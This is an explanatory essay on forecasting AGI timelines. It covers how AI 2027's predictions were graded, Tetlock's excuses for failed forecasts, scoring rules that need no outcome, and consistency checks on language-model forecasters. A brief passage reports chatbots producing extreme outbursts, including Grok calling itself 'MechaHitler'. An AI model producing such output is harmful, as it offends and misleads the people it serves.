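In April 2026 the forecasts, which had been getting later, moved earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. That is an earlier milestone than AGI, so these dates can't be added directly to the table. In August the project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

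At publication, then, neither man had a median in 2027, but many readers took the title as the forecast. *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The project complained that several newspapers had compared the scenario's date with the authors' new medians, and had attributed to Kokotajlo the default output of a website that was using Lifland's settings. Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, if "2031" means the middle of that year. Someone who compares the new median with the title will think it moved by eight.

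Reading the title of AI 2027 as a confident forecast will also distort its final grade. If 2027 ends without AGI, a reader who makes this mistake will give the forecasters the worst possible Brier score, 1. But Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028, so he gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and his score on that question would be better than 0.25. If AGI does arrive in 2027, the same reader will give the forecasters full marks for confidence they didn't have.

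The authors are partly responsible for the confusion. They chose the title, and 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began the first draft in January 2024. His median moved to 2028 while they were writing, but they kept the story's original date. They emphasised their uncertainty in the original text and have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword.

### Measuring pace

A scenario can describe events well even if each one happens slightly later than predicted, but true-or-false grading would not show this. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore measures how fast events have progressed relative to the scenario's timeline. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they have taken twice as long as in the scenario to reach the same point.

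The simplest item is OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the pace was roughly 0.33 times the predicted one. But a private company's valuation changes only when investors agree on a new price, so part of the delay may reflect the timing of a deal. OpenAI's revenue, which grows more steadily, was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

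The coding time horizon is harder to grade. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long programming tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. To calculate the pace of progress, the graders find when the predicted curve reaches the latest measured horizon, then divide the time the curve needed by the time that has passed. They got two answers, 1.04 and 0.66, from the same measurements. Over eight months, a pace of 1.04 means that actual progress matched 8.3 months of predicted progress, and 0.66 means that it matched only 5.3 months.

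The authors report both figures, which differ because they come from different curves. The graph they shared in April 2025 contained an error and rose too fast. Grading against that graph gives a pace of 0.66, while grading against a central path of the model behind it gives 1.04. A reader who relied on the graph should use 0.66. Someone deciding whether to trust the model could reasonably use 1.04, provided the authors can show that they found an error and did not pick a more convenient path afterwards.

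The overall pace also depends on how the items are combined. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors thought both figures gave computing power too much weight, so they first combined the items within each category and then combined the categories. That gave between 58% and 66%, and they chose roughly 65% as the headline figure.

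They graded the story's qualitative claims separately, in words, and found most of them on schedule. AI agents had appeared but were slow to gain many users, as predicted. The race between companies was closer than in the story, where OpenBrain led by three to nine months. The graders put the real lead at two months at most.

### From a pace to a date

To convert a pace into a date, divide the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace. In the scenario, coding becomes fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after the start of April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, ending in December 2027. Superintelligence, 33 months away in the scenario, would take about 51 months. These results match the project's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The table applies the same calculation to the other figures from the first grading.

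| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice between averages therefore moves the first date by eleven months, without any disagreement about what happened in 2025.

The calculation assumes that reality will follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. The authors doubted this from the start because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff. When they put the slower growth into their model, the dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

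In *AI 2027*, progress accelerates because AI makes AI research faster, by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. A further reason for doubt is that this speed-up was well behind schedule at the first grading, mainly because the scenario started from too high an estimate. *AI 2027* came out before METR released a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. The dates in the right-hand column depend most on this speed-up, and we can't tell from an average over revenue, chips and test scores whether it will catch up.

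In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. It calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, and Kokotajlo added that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%. He based his own forecast mostly on a model that combines three other methods, and moved the model's date one month earlier to account for the pace.

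### When forecasters grade themselves

The rise from 65% to 75% does not show that AI progress accelerated, because the project had removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 predictions about computing power from the list. The removed benchmark predictions included one of the worst misses, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. AI 2027 had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

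Removing slow items raises the average pace even if nothing speeds up. Four categories with paces of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 average 0.65, and without the first one they average 0.8. Dropping an old item can be sensible when estimating the current pace, since a missed deadline from 2025 is weak evidence about the pace in 2026. But a grade for the forecasters' record should still count the miss.

Kurzweil's case shows how far a forecaster's own grades can differ from those of outsiders, and the AI Futures Project made the same kinds of choices when it graded its own predictions. It chose which items to grade and which averages and curves to use. It also judged that a prediction about workers giving instructions to coding agents through Slack or Teams was right in "spirit", though few people seemed to be doing that. This is close to Kurzweil's "essentially correct". One reader objected that the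 project had graded the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company, and had never defined how often "frequently updated" models should be updated.

In other respects, the project graded itself much more strictly than Kurzweil graded himself. Its first headline figure was lower than two other averages it could have used. It published the individual grades and gave itself little credit for describing things that were already true in April 2025. It called its story about a Chinese awakening in mid-2026 more of a miss, and public interest in AI its biggest error. It questioned whether it should have chosen a better measure of that interest, because AI seemed far more prominent than its chosen survey showed, but it did not switch to a more favorable one.

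A comparison with other forecasters helps a little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose participants also overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 (they predicted 88%, and it was 81%), so AI 2027's miss on that benchmark was a common one. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. However, the AI Futures Project helped to write this analysis too. No group like Armstrong's volunteers, who had no part in writing the April 2025 text, has graded every claim in it.

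The pace calculation and the model's three methods pointed to similar dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version of one method before he set his own inputs for it.

### Telling an excuse from a fair point

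Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes seven defences that political experts used when their forecasts failed. The examples here are invented, except the fourth, which paraphrases Kurzweil.

| Defence | How it might sound in a forecast about AI |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I assumed that no government would slow AI down." |
| Something from outside intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips." |
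| It almost happened | "The machine fooled one judge and nearly fooled another." |
| Only the timing was off | "It passed the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029." |
| The subject can't be predicted | "Nobody could have known what AI would do." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn people too early than too late." |
| Unlikely things happen | "I said 2%, and such events do occur." |

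Any of these can be true. Tetlock complained that experts used them mostly after failures. Someone whose forecast came true rarely volunteers that she was almost wrong or that she got lucky.

A fair way to test a forecaster's excuse is to write it into the original prediction and grade the result. She is entitled to the excuse if the prediction already included it. If she adds it later, she also has to apply it to her successes and her rivals' predictions, and accept that she is defending a weaker claim.

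Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that the top supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. IBM expected to have such a machine running in 2012, and he dismissed the difference as only a few years. Allowing for that delay changes the prediction to "by about 2012", which was a respectable forecast. But the delay mattered to anyone who had planned to use the predicted computer in 2009. They would have had an eighth of the power or less, because IBM's planned machine was nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one in existence in late 2010.

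He made the same defence in advance for his bet with Kapor. If a machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor wins the money, but he asks whose vision of the future was correct. This question has a rough numerical answer. Suppose Kurzweil's view implies a 70% chance of a pass by the end of 2029 and a 15% chance of a first pass between 2030 and 2033, while Kapor's view implies 10% and 5%. A pass by the end of 2029 would favour Kurzweil's view by seven to one. A first pass in 2033 would lose him the bet but still favour his view by three to one.

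Conditions are harder to judge, because forecasters often leave them unstated. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as some chatbots' outbursts in 2023 and 2024. A footnote excluded cases where users had encouraged the behaviour. In 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly without their encouragement. The authors could fairly cite their footnote, which was public beforehand, or say that it did not settle the case.

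The project's newest condition passes the test only for recent forecasts. In August 2026 the project announced that its dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, though some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. If governments halt the largest training runs in 2027, there will be no actual outcome for scoring the August forecasts, and someone would have to estimate what the laboratories could have built. The April 2025 medians did not include that condition, so a late arrival should count fully against them.

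## Scoring forecasters against one another when there is no outcome

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast that never gets an outcome. The AI Futures Project's August dates will be such forecasts if governments slow AI down. Economists and computer scientists have designed methods for scoring a forecaster in these cases by comparing her answer with other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of them.

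A forecast may have no outcome to be scored against because the question is vague, as with "AGI by 2030", or because the outcome is too far off. A forecast about 2070 will resolve too late to reward anybody's work in 2026. Catastrophes cause a different problem, because they leave nobody to pay or be paid. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy civilisation by 2040, and an organiser promises to pay her in 2041 according to her Brier score. She can collect only if the catastrophe hasn't happened, and in that case her penalty is the square of the probability she stated, so she does best to state 0% whatever she believes.

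When a question has no outcome, organisers usually just ask people what they think and pay them a flat fee or nothing, as the surveys of AI researchers do. Lehmann argues that this mostly works well enough, and that a new method has to do better.

### Why paying for agreement hides what people know

The simplest method rewards people whose answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game to label large numbers of images cheaply. It showed two players the same picture and rewarded them if they gave it the same label. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx will score better by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably can't identify the species.

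The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose forecasters all start with a 30% credence in AGI by 2030, and each privately learns one piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Favourable evidence raises a forecaster's credence to 50%, and unfavourable evidence lowers it to about 16%.

Suppose a forecaster with favourable evidence believes 50%. She thinks a colleague's evidence is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, which would lead him to an honest forecast of 50% or 16%, so she expects his forecast to average 33%. If her penalty is the squared distance between their two forecasts, her best answer is 33%. Her colleague can reason the same way, so she should expect him to adjust his forecast too, and change hers again in response. The adjustments stop only when everyone states the same number regardless of their evidence, at which point the organiser learns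 nothing about what any of them found.

### Scoring against a group

Proxy scoring compares a forecaster with a combination of many forecasts, usually their average. The organiser treats the average, m, as if it were the truth and scores her stated forecast, r, against it with a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, the part of the penalty she can influence is (r − m)², so she does best by reporting the value she expects m to have. A crowd's average is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts in it. If she regards the average as the best available guide to the truth and thinks everybody else is honest, she has some reason to report her own belief.

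Averaging doesn't solve the problem in the example, though. If AGI is coming, 70% of a large group will have favourable evidence, and the group's honest forecasts will average 40%. If it isn't, they will average 26%. The forecaster who puts the chance at 50% still expects an average of 33%, because averaging forecasts doesn't make full use of the evidence behind them. According to Lehmann, the designers of proxy scoring acknowledge that it doesn't fully guarantee honesty in theory.

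In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a method of the same name that scores two groups of forecasters against each other. An organiser recruits people with excellent forecasting records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely their forecast matches the other group's median. Nobody can improve their score by moving their own group's median, and anyone who wants to coordinate answers first has to find a way to contact someone in the other group.

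The paper illustrates the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if they all agree. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium if all three give it, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer, the only equilibrium is 500 million. The second condition is doubtful for AGI, since careful people who have studied the question for years still reach very different answers.

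Karger and colleagues also describe a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. If she gives the truth weight a and agreement weight b, she reports

(a × her own estimate + b × the average she expects from others) / (a + b)

The model assumes that everybody receives unbiased information and nobody has a prior opinion. A forecaster therefore expects the others' average to equal her own estimate, so she loses nothing by being honest. The forecasters in the example above did share a prior opinion of 30%, so the one who believed 50% expected the others' estimates to be lower.

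### The 2021 experiment

To check whether reciprocal scoring makes people more accurate, Karger and colleagues used questions that did have outcomes. In June 2021 they asked people online for ten forecasts about the last day of that month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes. For each quantity, participants gave five values, which they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained in three randomly assigned groups:

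- 433 had no incentive to be accurate and entered a lottery for five prizes of $100.
- 423 competed for the same prizes by getting close to the actual outcomes.
- 428 competed for them by getting close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters.

The table gives the median participant's error in each group, in standard deviations of the no-incentive group's error. Lower numbers are better. Zero is the average error, and the medians are all negative because a few very bad forecasters raised that average.

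| Group | Error of the middle value | Error of all five values |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Scoring people on superforecasters' answers produced an improvement of 0.18 when judged by the middle value, compared with 0.19 from scoring them on outcomes. When judged by all five values, the improvement was about two thirds as large as that from scoring on outcomes (0.19 compared with 0.29), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

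That shortfall may be partly an artefact of the second measure, which adds up the squared distances from the five values to the outcome. This favours people who bunch their values together, even if they should be uncertain. The typical range from the lowest to the highest value was narrower in the outcome group on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two.

The near tie in median error is also less certain than it looks. Outcome scoring was ahead by 0.06 on average error, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.19. The upper end is as large as outcome scoring's whole advantage over no incentive, which was 0.18 on the same measure. Both incentives did clearly beat the lottery in the main test, and both groups spent somewhat longer on the survey, with medians of 41 and 44 minutes compared with 37.

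But the experiment did not test the two-group scheme, because the superforecasters were a separate reference panel. Participants were told that the panel was known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and they had good reason to believe it. Lehmann points out that this design is closer to proxy scoring, and that two groups of equal skill might behave differently. The questions were also easy to agree on because anybody could look up last week's oil price and start from there, whereas forecasters of AGI have no comparable starting point.

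### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the advantage of joining the majority by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. A respondent who chose answer k scores

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

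Here xₖ is the share of the group that chose k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions of that share. The first term is positive if her answer was more common than the group predicted. The second term measures how far her prediction pⱼ was from the actual share xⱼ, added up over all possible answers j. It is zero if she predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise. An organiser can give the second term more or less weight. With equal weights, as here, the group's scores add up to zero.

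Suppose ten people answer the question "Does AGI exist now?" Three say yes, and each predicts that 25% of the group will say yes. Seven say no, and each predicts 10%. The geometric mean of the ten predictions is 13%, but the actual share is 30%.

| | Each of the three who say yes | Each of the seven who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Answer more or less common than predicted | ln(0.30 / 0.13) = +0.82 | ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.20 |
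| Accuracy of own prediction | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Total | +0.82 | −0.35 |

The minority answer wins, although seven people in ten disagree with it. This shows only that more people think AGI exists than the group expected, not that AGI exists.

The incentive to be honest comes from what each person expects beforehand. A person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about what others think, so people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. In the example, someone who thinks AGI exists expects 25% of people to agree with her and the group's predictions to average about 13%, since most of the group will predict 10%. If we treat her expectations as exact, she expects a first term of +0.69 if she says yes and −0.14 if she says no. Someone who thinks AGI doesn't exist expects a first term of −0.09 for yes and +0.02 for no, so both do best by giving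 their real opinion.

This result assumes that everybody starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, that these beliefs then differ only because of each person's own opinion, and that everybody expects the others to be honest. The original proof also needs a very large group, so the ten people here only illustrate the arithmetic. Later versions work for small groups but are more complicated. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often have very different starting beliefs. That seems likely for AGI too, because someone who spends her days among AI researchers and someone who doesn't will predict others' opinions differently even if they hold the same opinion themselves.

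Even if the assumptions held, the serum could elicit only honest opinions. Some of the three might say yes because they know more about current systems, and others because they use "AGI" more loosely, but they would all get the same score.

Tests of the serum have mostly measured the effect of telling participants that honest answers will earn the most, rather than the effect of the formula itself. Researchers usually tell participants this because the formula is hard to explain, a practice that Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It seems to work. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to hand over real money gave away 44% of their earnings, while people who faced a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%. A third group, which faced the hypothetical choice but was also told that honesty would earn the most, said 47%. But the claim could have had this effect without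 any formula behind it, and it is true only if the serum's assumptions hold.

They apparently didn't hold in a study that used the serum for long-range forecasts of energy prices. As Lehmann points out, experts who predicted a middling price rise would have scored worse than those who predicted either a smaller or a larger one. No sensible measure of accuracy would rank them in that order.

### A market that ends at random

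*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) is based on the idea that the forecast of a person who has seen more evidence can be used in place of the outcome. To check this, suppose that in the earlier example, where a forecaster believes 50% and her colleagues started from 30%, the organiser compares her with somebody who has correctly combined the evidence of several other forecasters.

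| Whom the organiser compares her with | Her best answer if she believes 50% |
|---|---|
| One colleague | 33% |
| Somebody with three forecasters' evidence | 37% |
| Somebody with ten forecasters' evidence | 44% |
| Somebody with thirty forecasters' evidence | 49% |
| The actual outcome | 50% |

The better informed the comparison, the less she gains by shading her forecast. A self-resolving market finds such a well-informed person by letting forecasters see what came before them:

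1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and states a probability once.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, the market will collect 20 forecasts on average.
3. When the market ends, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everybody else gets a payment that depends on whether she moved the market closer to the last forecast.

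If a forecaster moves the probability from q to r and the last forecast is z, her payment is z ln(r/q) + (1 − z) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)). If she raises it from 20% to 40%, she gains 0.20 when the last forecast is 50% and loses 0.19 when it is 10%. She gets nothing for repeating the previous number, so a group that copies a single number from start to finish earns only the flat fees.

The flat fee deals with the temptation to exaggerate that the open record creates for late forecasters. A forecaster near the end has seen almost everyone else's reports and could exaggerate to pull the final number towards her own. Early forecasters have less influence because much more evidence will arrive after them. No forecaster knows whether she is near the end. If the market has a 5% chance of ending after each report and the last five forecasters get the fee, any given forecaster has a 23% chance of being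 one of them (1 − 0.95⁵).

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough forecasters at the end get the flat fee. They assume that forecasters are rational, risk-neutral and start with the same belief, and that once the outcome is known, learning one forecaster's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions, but the last one fits AGI badly. Forecasters read the same papers and try the same models, so thirty of them may have little more evidence than three, and they will tend to err in the same direction. The assumption also requires a definite outcome, which doesn't exist if "AGI" has no settled meaning.

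Experiments with simpler markets of this kind are inconclusive. In a trial by Ahlstrom-Vij, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn. A market that paid out on its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid out on the true share. But few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so Lehmann suspects they treated the two markets alike because they didn't notice the difference.

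### Resolving on evidence instead of belief

A self-resolving market still settles its question with somebody's opinion. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling it with evidence that traders submit. Traders can bet, submit evidence or do both, and the market pays more for evidence while its forecast is still uncertain. It closes after collecting a fixed number of pieces of evidence.

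Their main example is the question of which of two language models is better at some task. Each item of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports a model that answers correctly. When the market closes, the organiser works out each model's share of correct answers, θ, and picks a winner at random, with odds that favour the higher share. The chance that model A wins is

e^(θ_A/τ) / (e^(θ_A/τ) + e^(θ_B/τ))

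where τ is a setting that controls how strongly the odds favour the better model. If A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and B answers 40, A wins with probability 88% when τ is 0.1 but only 55% when τ is 1. The same evidence can therefore justify quite different prices, depending on a number that the organiser chose.

Traders who have bet on A might withhold questions that A gets wrong. Suppose a trader has five questions that only B can answer, and that all other submissions split 60 to 40 in A's favour. With τ at 0.1 and a market that closes after 100 questions, A has an 80% chance of winning if she submits them and an 88% chance if she doesn't. If the market closes after 1,000 questions, withholding them changes A's chance by less than one percentage point. Hossain and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so traders in a large market have little reason to withhold questions.

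This design suits a question like "Does this system outperform accountants at accountants' work?", because traders could submit real tasks and other people could inspect them afterwards. It works less well for "Is this system AGI?", where people disagree about which tasks count. The paper distinguishes a trader's belief about the event from her belief about how the market will resolve, and the market's prices measure the second. The proposal uses a language model to reject bad or duplicate evidence, and traders who disagree with its decision can stake money on a challenge. Some traders will object to using a language model as the judge when the question is whether a language model is AGI.

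### Leaving the scoring to a later judge

An organiser could instead store the forecasts and have someone who knows more score them in twenty or fifty years. The judge might be a historian with access to the laboratories' records, or an AI system much better informed than anyone alive now. Forecasters would then have to predict a verdict based on more evidence than they have, which the table of comparisons suggests is the right incentive.

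Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anybody will apply it, although the reward shrinks in proportion. This holds only if that chance doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster has a 40% credence in AGI by 2030. She thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will return to the question if AGI arrives by then, but only a 20% chance if it doesn't, because people will have lost interest. If she does get a score, the probability that AGI has arrived is 73% (0.32 / 0.44), so she maximizes her expected score by stating 73%. If the forecast is about a catastrophe that would leave nobody to score it, the rule instead rewards her for understating the probability.

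A later judge can settle facts that are hidden now, but forecasters would still have to guess which definition of AGI the judge will choose. If the judge were an AI system, its developer might influence that choice and have a stake in the answer.

### What honesty costs when the group is wrong

Every method that compares forecasters with one another penalizes a forecaster who is right when the others share a mistake. Suppose the reference group says 5%, and a forecaster has good reasons to believe 40%. For three possible answers she could give, the second column of the table shows her penalty under reciprocal scoring, and the third shows the Brier score she would expect, given her own credence, if the outcome were eventually known.

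| Stated forecast | Squared distance from the group | Expected Brier score on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.3625 |
| 12% | 0.0049 | 0.3184 |
| 40% | 0.1225 | 0.2400 |

Reporting her own 40% raises her penalty by 0.1225 under reciprocal scoring, exactly as much as copying the group's 5% would raise her expected penalty under outcome scoring. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the group will say 5% and a 20% chance that it has found the same reasons she has and will say 40%, her best answer under reciprocal scoring is 12%. Readers of that 12% can't tell that she believes 40%. Members of the reference group may also privately believe 40% and say 5% because they expect everyone else to.

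Karger and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an organiser should recruit only people with strong records, because forecasters don't gain by predicting bias in a group that rarely shows any. That reply is persuasive for oil prices but much weaker for AI, where superforecasters gave a system a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal.

They reply that large teams will find most private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But one person who finds it won't move the median unless she convinces about half her team, and if the information is a confidential laboratory result, she probably can't find it at all.

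Their own trial of the two-group scheme shows how a shared error can arise. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how far various policies would reduce the number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.83), and later studies supported parts of the ranking. But their combined median for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000. Under the scheme, anyone who had predicted 317,000 would have scored very badly.

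Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and 7 said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference between their beliefs and their reports at 15%. Four participants had expected the other team to be biased, and three had thought they knew something the other team didn't.

### Collusion and the evidence so far

A group can also raise its scores by agreeing to give the same wrong answer. Suppose an organiser of the Bayesian truth serum gives the prediction term half its usual weight, and ten people all say that AGI exists while predicting that only 1% will say so. Each would gain 4.6 for a surprisingly common answer and lose 2.3 for an inaccurate prediction, leaving a net score of 2.3. If they had answered honestly, as in the earlier example, they would have averaged about 0.05.

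Participants found a similar trick in an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who paid people over many rounds for reports that matched in a particular way. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while those paid a flat fee told the truth more often. The experiment favoured the flat fee because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. To make collusion harder, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how people reason and using more than two teams.

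The best evidence for these methods comes from a study of "peer betting" by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles they were drawing from, and could do tedious extra work to draw more marbles. People who bet on the truth did the most work, people who bet on one another's answers did less, and people paid a flat fee did the least. More work led to more accurate answers. The researchers explained the payments in full, so they were testing the method itself. But marbles drawn from a box satisfy the theory's assumptions almost perfectly.

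Lehmann finds the evidence for the whole field "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using these methods in science, policy or business. He blames the methods' complexity, since an incentive that people don't understand can't affect what they do. He also notes at least six times that the participants in a study barely did better than random guessing. Such people have little private knowledge to reveal, so we can learn little from their results about how specialists would respond.

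Supporters of reciprocal scoring argue that if every team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*). For AGI, however, there are easier answers to converge on, such as the latest Metaculus median, which every team can look up and knows the others can too.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and two colleagues, 2022) proposes a more modest role for such scores, as a supplement to scores on real outcomes. If half of the forecaster's penalty came from the outcome and half from the group that said 5%, her best answer would be 22.5%, midway between the group's forecast and her own belief of 40%. Her answer would still misstate her belief, but readers who knew the weights and the group's forecast could work backwards to her 40%.

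Organisers could also ask for a forecaster's own belief separately from the prediction they score. Karger and colleagues mention a variant in which forecasters predict what each of several rival schools of thought will say. A forecaster could then earn a good score by predicting that sceptics of rapid AI progress will say 5% and believers will say 60%, and state her own 40% separately. Nobody could score the 40%, but stating it would not lower her score.

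## Testing whether beliefs are coherent and revised reasonably

Readers can compare a forecaster's 40% probability of AGI with her other forecasts and with what she said last year. Either comparison can expose a mistake even when there is no outcome or reference group to score the forecast against, provided she means the same thing by "AGI" throughout.

### Forecasts that can't all be right

AGI by 2035 can't be less likely than AGI by 2030, because every future with AGI by 2030 also has it by 2035. The experts who gave a surge in world output a higher chance by 2070 than by 2100 broke this rule. Similarly, if meeting a stricter definition guarantees meeting a looser one, the stricter one can't be more likely to be met. HLMI covers more tasks than LEAP's version of AGI, but only LEAP's version has to be on sale, so a forecaster could coherently give either one the higher probability.

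The usual argument for such rules uses bets. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2035. She should then consider $40 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030, and $35 a fair price for the same ticket with a 2035 deadline. A bettor sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, which puts him $5 ahead. If AGI arrives by 2030, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it hasn't arrived by 2035, neither pays. If it arrives in between, she owes him $100. He makes $5 or $105 without knowing anything about AI. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair individually but that together are certain to lose her money. She loses whatever standard the resolver uses for AGI, as long as he applies the same one to both tickets.

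Most people would notice two dates in the wrong order if they saw them side by side. Mistakes with conditional forecasts are harder to spot. Suppose another forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance. If it does arrive by then, she sees a 50% chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2040. She gives a 10% chance to both happening, although her first two numbers imply 20% (0.4 × 0.5). The bettor offers her three bets at her own prices:

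- He pays her $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if both AGI and the surge in growth happen.
- He sells her a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the surge happens. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, he cancels this bet and refunds her.
- He sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $50 if AGI arrives by 2030.

| Bettor's gain from | AGI and a surge | AGI without a surge | No AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$90 | −$10 | −$10 |
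| Second bet | −$50 | +$50 | $0 |
| Third bet | −$30 | −$30 | +$20 |
| All three | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

She loses $10 whatever happens. She could fix the problem by changing any of her three numbers, and the bets don't show which one is wrong.

### Ten checks on AI forecasters

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing AI systems for consistency when nobody can tell whether their answers are correct. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted themselves even when asked whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended this work to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) and looked for a better way to measure violations. The earlier measures mostly counted percentage points, so they scored forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite as equally inconsistent with forecasts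 of 89% and 1%. But a forecast of 89% implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, and 11% and 1% disagree much more than 50% and 60% do.

The new measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting the inconsistency. Suppose a model gives 50% to "AGI by 2030" and 60% to "no AGI by 2030". The trader can change these prices, and he gets paid by the same logarithmic rule as in a self-resolving market, except that the actual outcome settles the bets. He does best by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%, which earns him roughly 0.010 whether or not AGI arrives. If a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

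−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 89% and 1%, the profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was 0.01 or more. Their second measure is how many standard deviations a model's answers are from those of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs.

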